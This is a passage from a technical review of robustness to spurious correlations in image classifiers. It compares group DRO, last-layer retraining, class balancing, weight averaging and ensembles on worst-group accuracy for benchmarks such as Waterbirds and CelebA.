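| SagNet | +1 | −2 | 81.6 | 30.5 | 85.8 |
| VREx | −1 | +1 | 81.8 | 56.3 | 87.3 |
| Group DRO | −1 | +1 | 80.4 | 32.5 | 87.5 |

RSC suppresses the features a network relies on most, MMD makes the features of different domains look alike, and SagNet reduces reliance on visual style. All three did better than ordinary training under diversity shift and worse under correlation shift. VREx, which penalizes differences in loss between domains, and group DRO did the opposite. No algorithm beat ordinary training under both kinds of shift.

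The reversal is less solid than the scores make it look. VREx and group DRO score +1 only because of ColoredMNIST, and on CelebA they led by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. SagNet's +1 on PACS comes from a lead of 0.1 points. The experimenters also chose the final models using data from the training domains for PACS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita, but from the test domain for ColoredMNIST and CelebA. This difference may explain some of the change in ranking.

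A further test on ImageNet-V2 supports the reversal. Ordinary training reached 32.4%, SagNet 31.0% and RSC 28.3%, so RSC did clearly worse than ordinary training even though it had shared first place under diversity shift.

OoD-Bench also does not measure worst-group accuracy. Its CelebA scores are averages over four groups of equal size, so a score of 87.2% is possible even if accuracy is only 49% on the worst group and 100% on the other three.

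Whether output ensembles help depends on the type of shortcut as well as the type of shift. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) separates class-specific spurious correlations, which point to exactly one wrong class (a sea background suggests a ship), from weak ones, which point to several. It reports that ensembling helps on images with weak spurious correlations. This fits the results of Lin and colleagues with 32 coloured patches. Waterbirds and CelebA have only two classes, so they contain only the class-specific kind.

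### Four kinds of subpopulation shift

Yang and colleagues studied subpopulation shift directly, in a benchmark called SubpopBench. Its twelve datasets include Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments, MultiNLI, clinical notes and several collections of chest X-rays. They treat an image as a combination of core features $x_{\text{core}}$ and attributes $a$, such as the background, and use Bayes' rule to split the prediction into three factors:

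$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y)$$

The first factor is the evidence from the bird itself, which stays the same between training and testing. The second is the evidence from the attribute, and the third is how common the class is.

Together, the last two factors give the odds against the correct label for a waterbird on land, before the bird's appearance is considered. Suppose that the bird's appearance and the background are independent once the label is known. A land background appears behind 95% of landbirds and 5% of waterbirds in training, so it multiplies the odds in favour of "landbird" by 19. Landbirds are also 3.3 times as common. The combined odds are therefore about 62 to 1 for "landbird", which is the ratio of the 3,498 landbirds on land to the 56 waterbirds on land in the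 training set. In the test set they are only 3.5 to 1. Every member of an ensemble learns from training data with the same 62 to 1 odds, and averaging their predictions does not correct this imbalance.

Yang and colleagues distinguish four basic shifts. The first is *spurious correlation*. In *attribute imbalance*, some attribute values are much rarer than others in the training data, and in *class imbalance*, some labels are much rarer. In *attribute generalization*, the test data contain attribute values that never occurred in training. Six of the twelve datasets combine two or more of these shifts, and Waterbirds has the first three.

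To measure the strength of a spurious correlation, they use the mutual information $I(A;Y)$ between attribute and label, scaled by the two entropies:

$$\frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(A)+H(Y)}$$

The normalized mutual information between the label and the spurious attribute is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. From the training counts, it is 0.67 for Waterbirds and 0.11 for CelebA. Yet networks tend to do worse on the worst group of CelebA, so the strength of the correlation is a poor predictor of how low worst-group accuracy will be.

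Existing methods improved worst-group accuracy under some of these shifts only. To find out where the gains came from, Yang and colleagues trained the features and the final classifier separately, giving equal weight to groups (or to classes, where group labels were missing) in one or the other. The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy compared with ordinary training, in percentage points:

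| Balanced part | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Attribute generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Final classifier | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

When the data contained a spurious correlation, almost all of the gain came from the final classifier. This agrees with what Izmailov and colleagues found by refitting last layers.

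No method in SubpopBench helped with attribute generalization, which is the closest of the four shifts to the new styles and new camera sites of DomainBed. Weight averaging has its best record on shifts of that sort. The shifts where the SubpopBench methods did help are roughly those where averaging has no record. SWAD is therefore worth running on the three SubpopBench datasets with unseen attributes, where it might well beat methods built for subpopulation shift.

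An average over datasets can hide large differences between them, just as an average over images can hide differences between groups. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, had a mean worst-group accuracy of 60.0% over the twelve datasets, compared with 59.9% for ordinary training. Mixup was 8.4 points better on Waterbirds, though the baseline there varied by 4.7 points between runs. It was 5.0 points worse on NICO++, a collection of objects in varied settings, and 4.3 points worse on the CheXpert X-rays.

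### Worst-group accuracy and precision

SubpopBench reports other metrics besides worst-group accuracy, including precision, the share of a classifier's predictions for a class that are correct. Across the trained models, worst-case precision fell as worst-group accuracy rose.

An invented example for CelebA shows how this can happen. The test set contains 180 blond men and 7,535 men with other hair. A classifier that recognizes 45% of the blond men and wrongly calls 1% of the others blond labels 81 men blond correctly and 75 incorrectly, so its precision for men is 52%. If a different training method raises the two rates to 90% and 5%, the classifier labels 162 men blond correctly and 377 incorrectly. Accuracy on the worst group doubles, but precision for men falls to 30%.

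Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the use. Yang and colleagues point to medical diagnosis, where low precision means many false alarms. The trade-off also means that an ensemble could compare well with group DRO on precision but have much lower worst-group accuracy, so a benchmark should report both.

Worst-group accuracy did rise together with "adjusted accuracy", an average that weights all groups equally. This correlation is less informative than it sounds because, with four groups, the worst one makes up a quarter of adjusted accuracy. By comparison, waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of ordinary training accuracy.

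### Larger models

Model size offers one of the clearest cases of average and worst-group error moving in opposite directions. In their 2020 paper, Sagawa and colleagues varied the size of a classifier while giving rare groups more weight in training. They divided each example's loss by its group's share of the data, $\hat p_g$:

$$\hat R(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\hat p_{g_i}}\,\ell\big(w;(x_i,y_i)\big)$$

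A waterbird on land then counts 62 times as much as a landbird on land, which cancels the 62-to-1 odds above.

For Waterbirds, they passed each image through a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18, computed between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of the resulting features, and fitted a linear classifier to them. The model with the lowest worst-group test error used 90 combinations, with a worst-group error of 17.7% on the training images and 26.6% on the test images. Among models large enough to fit all the training data, the lowest worst-group test error was 42.4%. For CelebA, they varied the width of a ten-layer ResNet. The narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, but this error rose above 60% in networks that fitted the training data perfectly. On both datasets, average test error fell as the models grew.

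These figures apply to the reweighted loss. With ordinary training, the worst-group error was high at every network size, so using a small network does not solve the problem by itself.

Sagawa and colleagues explain the harm by how many examples a large model has to memorize. A model large enough to fit every training example will do so, but more than one pattern can account for most of the data, and training tends to favour the one that leaves the fewest exceptions. Their synthetic data illustrate this with 3,000 training points. Each point has 100 noisy measurements of the core feature and 100 clean measurements of the shortcut, and the shortcut matches the label 90% of the time.

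A rule based on the shortcut leaves 300 exceptions to memorize. The best rule based on the core feature is wrong with probability $\Phi(-1)\approx16\%$, which leaves about 476. The shortcut therefore requires less memorization, even after reweighting. In these experiments, the worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and levelled off near 55% for large models.

If the shortcut matched the label only half the time, it would leave 1,500 exceptions, and the data would be easier to fit with the core feature. In the experiments, large models did beat small ones on the worst group when majority and minority groups were equally common, and also when the experimenters replaced the shortcut with noise.

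The harm does not seem to extend to pretrained networks in general. Yang and colleagues found mixed results when they compared ResNets with vision transformers on images. Changing the pretraining data had a more consistent effect. Worst-group accuracy rose when they replaced the standard ImageNet collection with a larger version, and rose again with SWAG, which is larger still. Izmailov and colleagues also got good worst-group accuracy from a large pretrained ConvNext, though only after refitting its last layer. A larger network with richer pretraining may recognize birds better from the start, so that predicting from the bird leaves fewer exceptions than predicting from the background. The random features of Sagawa and colleagues add capacity to memorize but no new information about birds.

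### Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy elsewhere?

Average gains do carry over on some benchmarks. *Accuracy on the Line*, a 2021 paper by Miller and colleagues, found that accuracy on new data from the training distribution strongly predicts accuracy under shift. This held for a wide range of models on variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images, wildlife camera photographs and a synthetic task. When the two accuracies are plotted against each other on axes that stretch differences near 0% and 100%, the models lie close to a straight line. If this held everywhere, anything that made a network better on ordinary test images would also make it better under shift, and shortcuts would rarely matter in practice.

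Accuracy on familiar data does not always predict accuracy on a new domain. On some pairs of domains in PACS, models with nearly the same accuracy on familiar data differ widely on the new domain, and on some pairs in TerraIncognita there is no clear trend. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the correlation can even turn negative when noisy data is combined with irrelevant features, or when there are shortcut features.

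Simple arithmetic for Waterbirds shows when to expect which. Minority groups make up 5% of the training distribution and 50% of the test set. Suppose that one network is $u$ points better than another on the majority groups and $v$ points worse on the minority groups. The differences in accuracy are

$$\Delta_{\text{familiar}}=0.95u-0.05v,\qquad \Delta_{\text{shifted}}=0.5u-0.5v$$

so the first network looks better on familiar data and is worse under shift whenever $u<v<19u$. With $u=1$ and $v=10$, it gains 0.45 points on familiar data and loses 4.5 under shift. Accuracy in the minority groups drops by ten.

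The same dataset can produce a rising or a falling line, depending on which networks someone compares. If the networks differ mainly in how well they recognize birds, accuracy improves on all groups together and the line rises. The line falls when they differ mainly in how much they rely on the background.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) go further in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, arguing that a dataset with the rising line is misspecified, meaning unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious correlations. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on a shortcut, and show that the line disappears when these conditions hold. They found the line in most of the leading datasets they checked. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an account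 of the work, the datasets came from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of realistic shifts.

According to Salaudeen et al. in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a dataset is suitable only if the link between shortcut and label reverses at test time or the shortcut becomes a much weaker signal. ColoredMNIST reverses the link, and Waterbirds weakens it until the background carries no information about the bird. A change from photographs to sketches does not necessarily do either.

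If any improvement in ordinary accuracy raises a benchmark's scores, SWAD could have achieved its gain on DomainBed without changing how much the network relies on shortcuts. On PACS, SWAD also raised accuracy on new images from the training domains.

The chest X-rays that Stanford HAI describes are a reason to be careful about treating the rising line as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare, even if the existing benchmarks contain real shifts. Images of collapsed lungs often show a tube that doctors inserted after the diagnosis. A network that detects the tube does well on these images but misses patients who have not yet been treated, who matter most.

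*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) answers the argument more directly by showing that the rising line can result from pooling different kinds of test examples. Its method, OODSelect, searches widely used benchmarks for subsets of test images on which the line does not hold. The images in the subsets it finds also have something meaningful in common. This matters because a search through enough subsets will always find some on which the better models do worse by chance.

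Despite the dispute, the rising line still describes many benchmarks. That does not justify using it to predict worst-group accuracy, because even a real shift that harms a small group may barely change the pooled average.

### Choosing a model without group labels

Every comparison so far also depends on how the final network is chosen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a domain generalization algorithm is incomplete without a rule for this choice. When they implemented everything carefully, ordinary training matched the best of the algorithms they tested on DomainBed.

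The choice matters even more for the worst group. Yang and colleagues recorded validation results throughout training and compared several rules for deciding which moment's network to keep. None of the rules used group labels. The table gives the worst-group accuracy lost, in percentage points, compared with an ideal rule that always picks the network with the best worst-group accuracy:

| Rule | CelebA | CheXpert | CivilComments | Mean of six datasets |
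|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy on the worst class | −5.0 | −0.4 | −3.2 | −1.8 |
| Highest balanced accuracy | −4.4 | −1.3 | −3.5 | −2.7 |
| Highest overall accuracy | −18.6 | −30.9 | −13.7 | −15.0 |

Choosing models by overall accuracy loses 15 points on average, far more than averaging typically gains on DomainBed. Choosing them by the accuracy of the worst *class* loses less than two points and needs only the ordinary labels.

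The rule works because a minority group is often a larger part of its class than of the whole dataset. Blond men are 0.9% of the CelebA test images but 6.8% of the images with blond hair. A network that rarely predicts "blond" does badly on that class, so the rule rejects it. But the rule is not very sensitive, since a ten-point change in accuracy on blond men changes the accuracy of the class by only 0.7 points. It would also fail if the groups with low accuracy were spread evenly over the classes.

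The way settings are selected can also change the baseline. When Yang and colleagues chose settings by worst-class accuracy, ordinary training reached 57.6% on the worst group of CelebA, compared with 41.1% to 47.8% for the main baselines in other papers. Other differences in training may have contributed to this gap. Still, a study that picks its averaged networks by worst-group accuracy and its baseline by overall accuracy could easily report a large gain that does not come from averaging.

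SWAD and the selective version of DiWA both use overall validation performance to decide which weights to average. On data with shortcuts, either method could therefore discard the networks that do best on the minority groups. Both could use worst-class accuracy instead, which requires no extra labels.

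## Interventions that raise worst-group accuracy, alone and with averaging

Averaging does not change the training objective, so an error that comes from minimizing the average loss remains in every model and in their average. Group DRO, group balancing and last-layer retraining change how much each group counts during training. In published comparisons on Waterbirds and CelebA, group DRO and last-layer retraining raise worst-group accuracy by roughly 17 to 44 points.

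### How the three methods work

Group DRO minimizes the loss of the group that currently has the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ L_g(\theta)\;=\;\min_\theta\ \max_{q}\ \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$$

The weights $q_g$ are non-negative and add up to 1. At each step, training multiplies each group's weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, rescales the weights and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. With $\eta=0.01$, if one group's loss stays 1 unit above another's, the ratio of its weight to the other's grows by a factor of 2.7 in 100 steps.

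Group DRO adjusts each group's weight using only losses on the training images. Once a network has memorized all 56 waterbirds on land, their loss is near zero and their weight stops rising, even if the network misclassifies new ones. Group DRO therefore needs early stopping or a strong penalty on large parameters.

Group balancing gives every group the same weight from the start, either by sampling each group equally often or by discarding images until the groups are equally large. With equal sampling on Waterbirds, each waterbird on land appears about 21 times per pass, while a typical landbird on land appears once in three passes. Discarding leaves only 224 of the 4,795 training images.

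Last-layer retraining avoids much of this problem because it balances the data only for the last layer. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) describes the original version, deep feature reweighting (DFR). DFR trains a network the ordinary way and freezes its features. From half of the validation set, it takes every image of the smallest group and equally many random images from each other group, then fits a new linear classifier to them. It repeats this with ten random selections and averages the results. On CelebA, one selection has about 92 images per group. That would be far too few to train a whole ResNet-50, but the last layer has only about 2,000 weights per class.

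The linear example from the theory of averaging shows why these methods change the error that all members share. Its core feature has strength 1 and unit noise, and every ordinary training run ended with the same error, 3.6% in the majority groups and 76% in the minority groups. In group-balanced data the shortcut no longer predicts the label, so its best weight is zero and the error becomes $\Phi(-1)\approx16\%$ in every group.

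In the same example, the intervention also raises average error. If minority groups make up 5% of the data, the error goes from 7% to 16%, because the classifier no longer uses a feature that usually predicted the label correctly.

### Results and the group labels behind them

Luo and colleagues compare their method, SAGE, with earlier ones on ResNet-50. Accuracies are in percent:

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
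|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 73.2 | 44.6 | 95.5 |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 89.9 | 88.9 | 93.9 |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | validation, also to fit the last layer | 92.9 | 88.3 | 91.3 |
| Just Train Twice | validation, to choose settings | 86.7 | 81.1 | 88.0 |
| Correct-N-Contrast | validation, to choose settings | 88.5 | 88.8 | 89.9 |
| MaskTune | none | 86.4 | 78.0 | 91.3 |
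| SAGE | none | 89.5 | 85.7 | 90.1 |

Just Train Twice gives more weight to images that a first network got wrong. Correct-N-Contrast trains the network to give images of the same class similar features even when the images contain different shortcuts. MaskTune hides the regions that a first network relied on most.

Luo and colleagues copied the Waterbirds and CelebA results for competing methods from earlier papers, so differences of one or two points between rows mean little. The gap between ordinary training and the other methods is much larger, but its size depends on the setup. Under the SubpopBench protocol of Yang and colleagues, quoted in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, group DRO raises worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 89.0% on CelebA and from 69.1% to 78.6% on Waterbirds, where the gain is 9.5 points instead of 16.7.

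Labeling is a large part of the effort these interventions require. Group DRO needs a group label for each of the 162,770 training images in CelebA. DFR needs group labels only for held-out images, but just 6% of the blond people in the validation set are men, so finding 92 blond men means checking about 1,500 blond faces.

Group labels can matter a great deal even when they are used only to choose settings. Without them, Just Train Twice's worst-group accuracy on CelebA drops from 81.1% to 40.6%, below that of ordinary training. Papers do not always count this as using group labels. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists Just Train Twice as needing no group labels for training or validation, yet gives the 81.1% figure, which was obtained with them.

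### Methods that need no group labels in training

Balancing the classes is the cheapest substitute for balancing the groups. In their 2023 paper, LaBonte and colleagues retrained the last layer on held-out data in several ways, using ResNet-50 for the two image datasets and BERT, a language model, for the two text datasets. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent:

| Data for the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
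|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 88.0 | 41.9 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
| Balanced classes | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| Balanced groups | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |
| Chosen by disagreement | 93.0 | 83.9 | 79.1 | 70.7 |

On CelebA, class balance accounts for 32 of the 45 points gained by full group balance. Waterbirds is a special case because its validation set shows each kind of bird equally often on both backgrounds. Any method that fits parameters to this set gets much of the benefit of group balancing without using group labels. This explains how unbalanced retraining reaches 88.0%.

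The method in the last row, selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), selects the held-out images on which the finished network and a copy from earlier in training differ most in their predicted probabilities. Images from the worst group are more common among these than in the held-out data. SELF then requests class labels for the selected images, in some cases as few as 20, and adjusts the last layer on them. It still uses a small set of group labels to choose settings. LaBonte and colleagues also prove, for a simplified linear last layer, that disagreement is higher on minority examples whichever of the two networks depends more on the shortcut.

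That result matters for averaging because two checkpoints from one run may differ most on the minority groups. Combining them could therefore change predictions for those groups more than for the rest, but the disagreement does not show which checkpoint is right.

Retraining the last layer can raise worst-group accuracy even without a balanced validation set. LaBonte and colleagues trained on 95% of the training data and retrained the last layer on the other 5%, using class balancing in both steps. Compared with class-balanced training on all the data, this raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 77.4% on Waterbirds, from 66.3% to 73.0% on CelebA and from 60.2% to 77.9% on CivilComments, but lowered it from 67.4% to 63.0% on MultiNLI. The retraining figures are the best of four splits, which slightly inflates them. LaBonte and colleagues have no explanation for the gain, since both parts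 of the data are equally imbalanced.

SAGE uses clusters in place of the missing group labels. It clusters the training images of each class by their CLIP features and adapts an image generator to produce new images from each cluster, with more new training images for rare clusters. It retrains the last layer on a second generated set, which has the same number of images from each cluster. The new training images alone raised worst-group accuracy from 73.2% to 77.5% on Waterbirds and from 44.6% to 49.8% on CelebA. Retraining the last layer alone reached up to 88.6% on Waterbirds and 82.6% on CelebA. Most of the improvement therefore came from the last layer, as in the experiments of Izmailov and colleagues.

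Li and colleagues estimate what the features would look like in balanced data. When a shortcut is strong, minority images lie closer to the average of the wrong class than to that of their own. Their method uses this to split each class into two parts, $U$ and $V$, and gives both parts the same weight in a corrected class average:

$$C_k=\tfrac12\,\text{mean}(U_k)+\tfrac12\,\text{mean}(V_k)$$

It then rescales the features to bring every image closer to its corrected average and trains a new classifier on them. Worst-group accuracy was 91.1% on Waterbirds and 84.3% on CelebA. The rescaling is fitted to validation images, so the Waterbirds result benefits from the balanced backgrounds in that validation set. The CelebA result is more convincing because its validation set has the same imbalance as its training set.

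Many of these methods look for images with a high loss, and mislabelled images also have a high loss. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, instead compare the training images with a reference set made mostly of minority images from the validation data. Each training image gets a score $f_i$, which is low if the image helps to bring the training set closer to the reference set, and a weight

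$$w_i\ \propto\ w_i^0\,e^{-f_i/\tau}$$

where $w_i^0$ is its starting weight. With $\tau=1$, an image that scores 2 points lower than another counts 7.4 times as much. The method needs group labels for the validation images, but only one ordinary training run with the new weights.

### What averaging adds to a corrected model

Voting is more likely to help once a correction has raised worst-group accuracy to about 90%, as long as the networks do not all fail on the same images. Both papers by LaBonte and colleagues note that Waterbirds contains wrong labels. Some shared failures are therefore unavoidable, because a network that correctly identifies a mislabeled bird is scored as wrong.

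DFR provides a limited test of averaging, since it already averages ten last layers. In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues also fitted the last layer to a single group-balanced subset and quoted the original results for comparison:

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One balanced subset | 91.6 ± 1.9 | 88.1 ± 1.0 | 79.2 ± 1.8 | 68.3 ± 1.8 |
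| Original DFR, average of ten | 91.1 ± 0.8 | 89.4 ± 0.9 | 78.8 ± 0.5 | 72.6 ± 0.3 |

The average is clearly ahead only on MultiNLI, but the two versions there also differ in their optimizer, their penalty on large weights and how they trained the features, so averaging may not be the cause. Averaging should have only a small effect on CelebA, because the ten selections contain different images from the large groups but the same 92 or so images of blond men. Averaging cannot remove an error that comes from those shared images.

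Luo and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict this. They retrained the last layer on a single balanced set of 728 CelebA images and got a worst-group accuracy of only 62.8%, about 25 points below the published DFR result. They didn't average over repeated selections of images or use DFR's penalty on large weights, and they attribute part of the shortfall to the random selection of images. But LaBonte and colleagues reached 88.1% with a single selection of about half as many images and a different penalty, so the missing penalty is a likelier cause of the shortfall than the lack of averaging.

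There is less evidence for averaging whole networks. Ramé and colleagues retrained the last layer on DiWA features for OfficeHome, but that dataset has no labelled shortcut and so no minority groups in the sense used here. No one seems to have measured worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA for averages of group DRO networks or for last layers retrained on averaged features. Better features would probably add little, since retraining the last layer on ordinary features already gives about 90% worst-group accuracy.

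Experiments with model size give some reason to try averaging after class balancing. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained networks of many sizes. Larger networks had higher average accuracy with or without class balancing. With a suitable form of balancing, they also had higher worst-group accuracy, by up to 12 points among networks that fitted the training data perfectly. Without balancing, or with the wrong form of it, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as size increased. Averaging also generally raises average accuracy, so its effect on worst-group accuracy might depend on balancing too, but the experiments did not test this.

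One promising combination is to fine-tune several networks from the same pretrained weights, each on a different class-balanced subset, and then average their weights. On CelebA, each subset would contain all 24,267 blond people and a random 18% of the non-blond people. Ten subsets would together cover about 85% of the non-blond people, and no subset would repeat a blond person. LaBonte and colleagues dismiss averaging here because nonlinear models "cannot be naively averaged" and several runs take too much compute. The first objection is too strong, since DiWA successfully averages nonlinear networks that share a starting point.

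### When worst-group accuracy collapses during training

LaBonte and colleagues (2024) showed that balancing classes can stop working if training continues too long. They compared ways to balance the classes while fine-tuning the image network ConvNeXt-V2 Base on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on CivilComments. Upsampling shows examples of the rarer class more often, upweighting multiplies their loss, and subsetting discards examples from the larger class.

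On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training whether classes were balanced by upsampling or upweighting, sometimes ending no higher than without balancing. The researchers suspect that the networks overfit to the minority group within the rarer class. In CelebA, that group is 1,387 blond men. By a rough count, upsampling shows the network each blond person about 67 times over the experiment's 20 passes, often enough to memorize these men, and each other person about 12 times.

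Training in this experiment was deliberately long, at about three times the usual number of steps on CelebA, and well-tuned early stopping seems to prevent the collapse. The experiment also tested class balancing, so it does not show how group-balanced sampling behaves. However, Izmailov and colleagues found a similar decline with group DRO on Waterbirds.

Averaging checkpoints from after the collapse would probably not undo it, because the networks have all memorized the same few people and share the resulting error. An exponential moving average also gives almost no weight to the better networks from before the collapse. With $\beta=0.99$, networks more than 500 steps old have a combined weight of $0.99^{500}$, or 0.7%, while the CelebA run lasted about 100,000 steps. SWAD chooses its window by the average validation loss, which barely reflects errors on blond men.

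A better rule would be to average checkpoints near the peak of worst-group accuracy, or of worst-class accuracy if there are no group labels. LaBonte and colleagues found that selecting by worst-class accuracy led to the same balancing method as selecting by worst-group accuracy on all three datasets. They used it to compare methods, so using it to choose an averaging window is an extrapolation. Averaging might also help little if the checkpoints near the peak are very similar.

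Subsetting avoids the repetition and worked best on CelebA, with a worst-group accuracy of 74.1%. It does harm on Waterbirds because the larger class, landbirds, contains a minority group of its own, landbirds on water. Cutting the landbirds to the number of waterbirds leaves only about 56 of the 184 images in that group. A mixed method discards some of the larger class and upsamples the smaller one to make up the remaining difference. It reached 81.1% on Waterbirds and 77.6% on CivilComments, the best results of the methods compared.

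### Ensembles whose members must differ

The members of an ordinary ensemble differ by chance. D-BAT (diversity by disagreement) and DivDis (diversify and disambiguate) train the members to disagree. Besides the labelled training set, both methods need unlabelled images in which the shortcut and the core feature predict different labels.

D-BAT trains networks one after another. Each has to fit the training labels while disagreeing with the earlier ones on the unlabelled images. For two classes, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that two networks give to "waterbird", the second network gets the penalty

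$$-\log\big(p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)p_2\big)$$

If $p_1$ is 0.9, the penalty is 1.71 when $p_2$ is also 0.9 and 0.20 when $p_2$ is 0.1. If the first network learned the background, the second can reduce its penalty by learning the bird, since the bird also fits the training labels.

DivDis puts several final layers on one shared network and trains them together. It penalises the mutual information between their predictions on unlabelled images, which is zero if one layer's prediction gives no information about another's. A few labels from the new data then determine which layer to keep.

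When ensemble members rely on different features, keeping one member makes more sense than averaging them. Suppose one member recognizes the bird and another the background. For a gull in a forest, they might give "waterbird" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which average to 0.5 and favor neither class. Diversity helps by providing a good candidate, but someone still needs labels to identify it.

In their 2023 review of related work, LaBonte and colleagues write that both methods suit training sets with no minority examples and do worse when there are some, as in Waterbirds and CelebA, but they give no figures there. The methods may do worse because the penalty also applies to unlabelled images on which bird and background match. Two networks that both recognize birds well would have to disagree on those images too, so at least one would have to be wrong.

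Diverse Prototypical Ensembles, To and colleagues' method, also trains its members to focus on different features and examples. Each member is a prototypical classifier, which represents each class by a point in feature space and assigns an image to the class with the nearest point. Training doesn't require group labels or an estimate of the number of groups. All members share one large feature extractor, so the ensemble needs only one pass through it, but the ensemble can't recover information that the extractor has lost.

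### A check by group before averaging

Two networks trained with different random seeds are enough to estimate whether a larger ensemble will help. On validation data with group labels, one measures each group's average accuracy $a_g$ and the share of its images on which the two networks disagree, $D_g$. In a task with two classes, the share that both get wrong is

$$B_g = 1-a_g-\tfrac12 D_g$$

Disagreement limits what voting can do. Suppose that $k$ of $M$ networks are right on an image, with $M$ odd. If they are the majority, voting improves on the average member by $(M-k)/M$. The share of pairs that disagree is $2k(M-k)/\big(M(M-1)\big)$, which is always larger when $k$ is more than half of $M$. The same argument works for losses when the majority is wrong. Averaged over a group, this gives

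$$\big|\text{Acc}_{\text{vote}}-a_g\big|\le D_g$$

where $a_g$ and $D_g$ are averages over all the members. With 5% disagreement, voting can therefore change accuracy by at most five points in either direction.

The share that both get wrong provides a guarantee in some cases. In a very large ensemble, an image that the majority gets wrong is one that at least a quarter of all pairs both get wrong. The error of the vote is therefore at most $4B_g$. If $B_g$ is no more than a quarter of the members' average error, voting cannot make the group worse. Some invented cases show how to read the numbers:

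| Worst group | Both wrong | Expected effect of voting |
|---|---|---|
| 40% accuracy, 5% disagreement | 57.5% | Accuracy stays between 35% and 45% |
| 40% accuracy, 45% disagreement | 37.5% | Accuracy probably falls |
| 90% accuracy, 2% disagreement | 9% | Accuracy stays between 88% and 92% |
| 90% accuracy, 15% disagreement | 2.5% | Accuracy does not fall and may rise a lot |

If the networks have 40% accuracy and 5% disagreement, they share a systematic error, and the remedy is to balance the data or retrain the last layer. If they disagree strongly at the same accuracy, the wrong answer has a small lead on most images, and voting selects it more consistently. At 90% accuracy, disagreement is a good sign because most images that one network gets wrong are classified correctly by others.

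These limits apply to majority votes but only roughly to averaged probabilities. For a weight average, it is safer to build the averaged network, recompute its batch-normalization statistics and measure each group's accuracy directly. The estimates are also noisy for small groups. CelebA's validation set has 182 blond men, so a measured disagreement of 5% has a standard error of 1.6 points.

Retraining the last layer changes both the networks' accuracy and how much they disagree, so both are worth checking again afterwards. The networks may now be mostly right on a group they all used to get wrong, and make different mistakes on it. Averaging may then be worth the extra compute.
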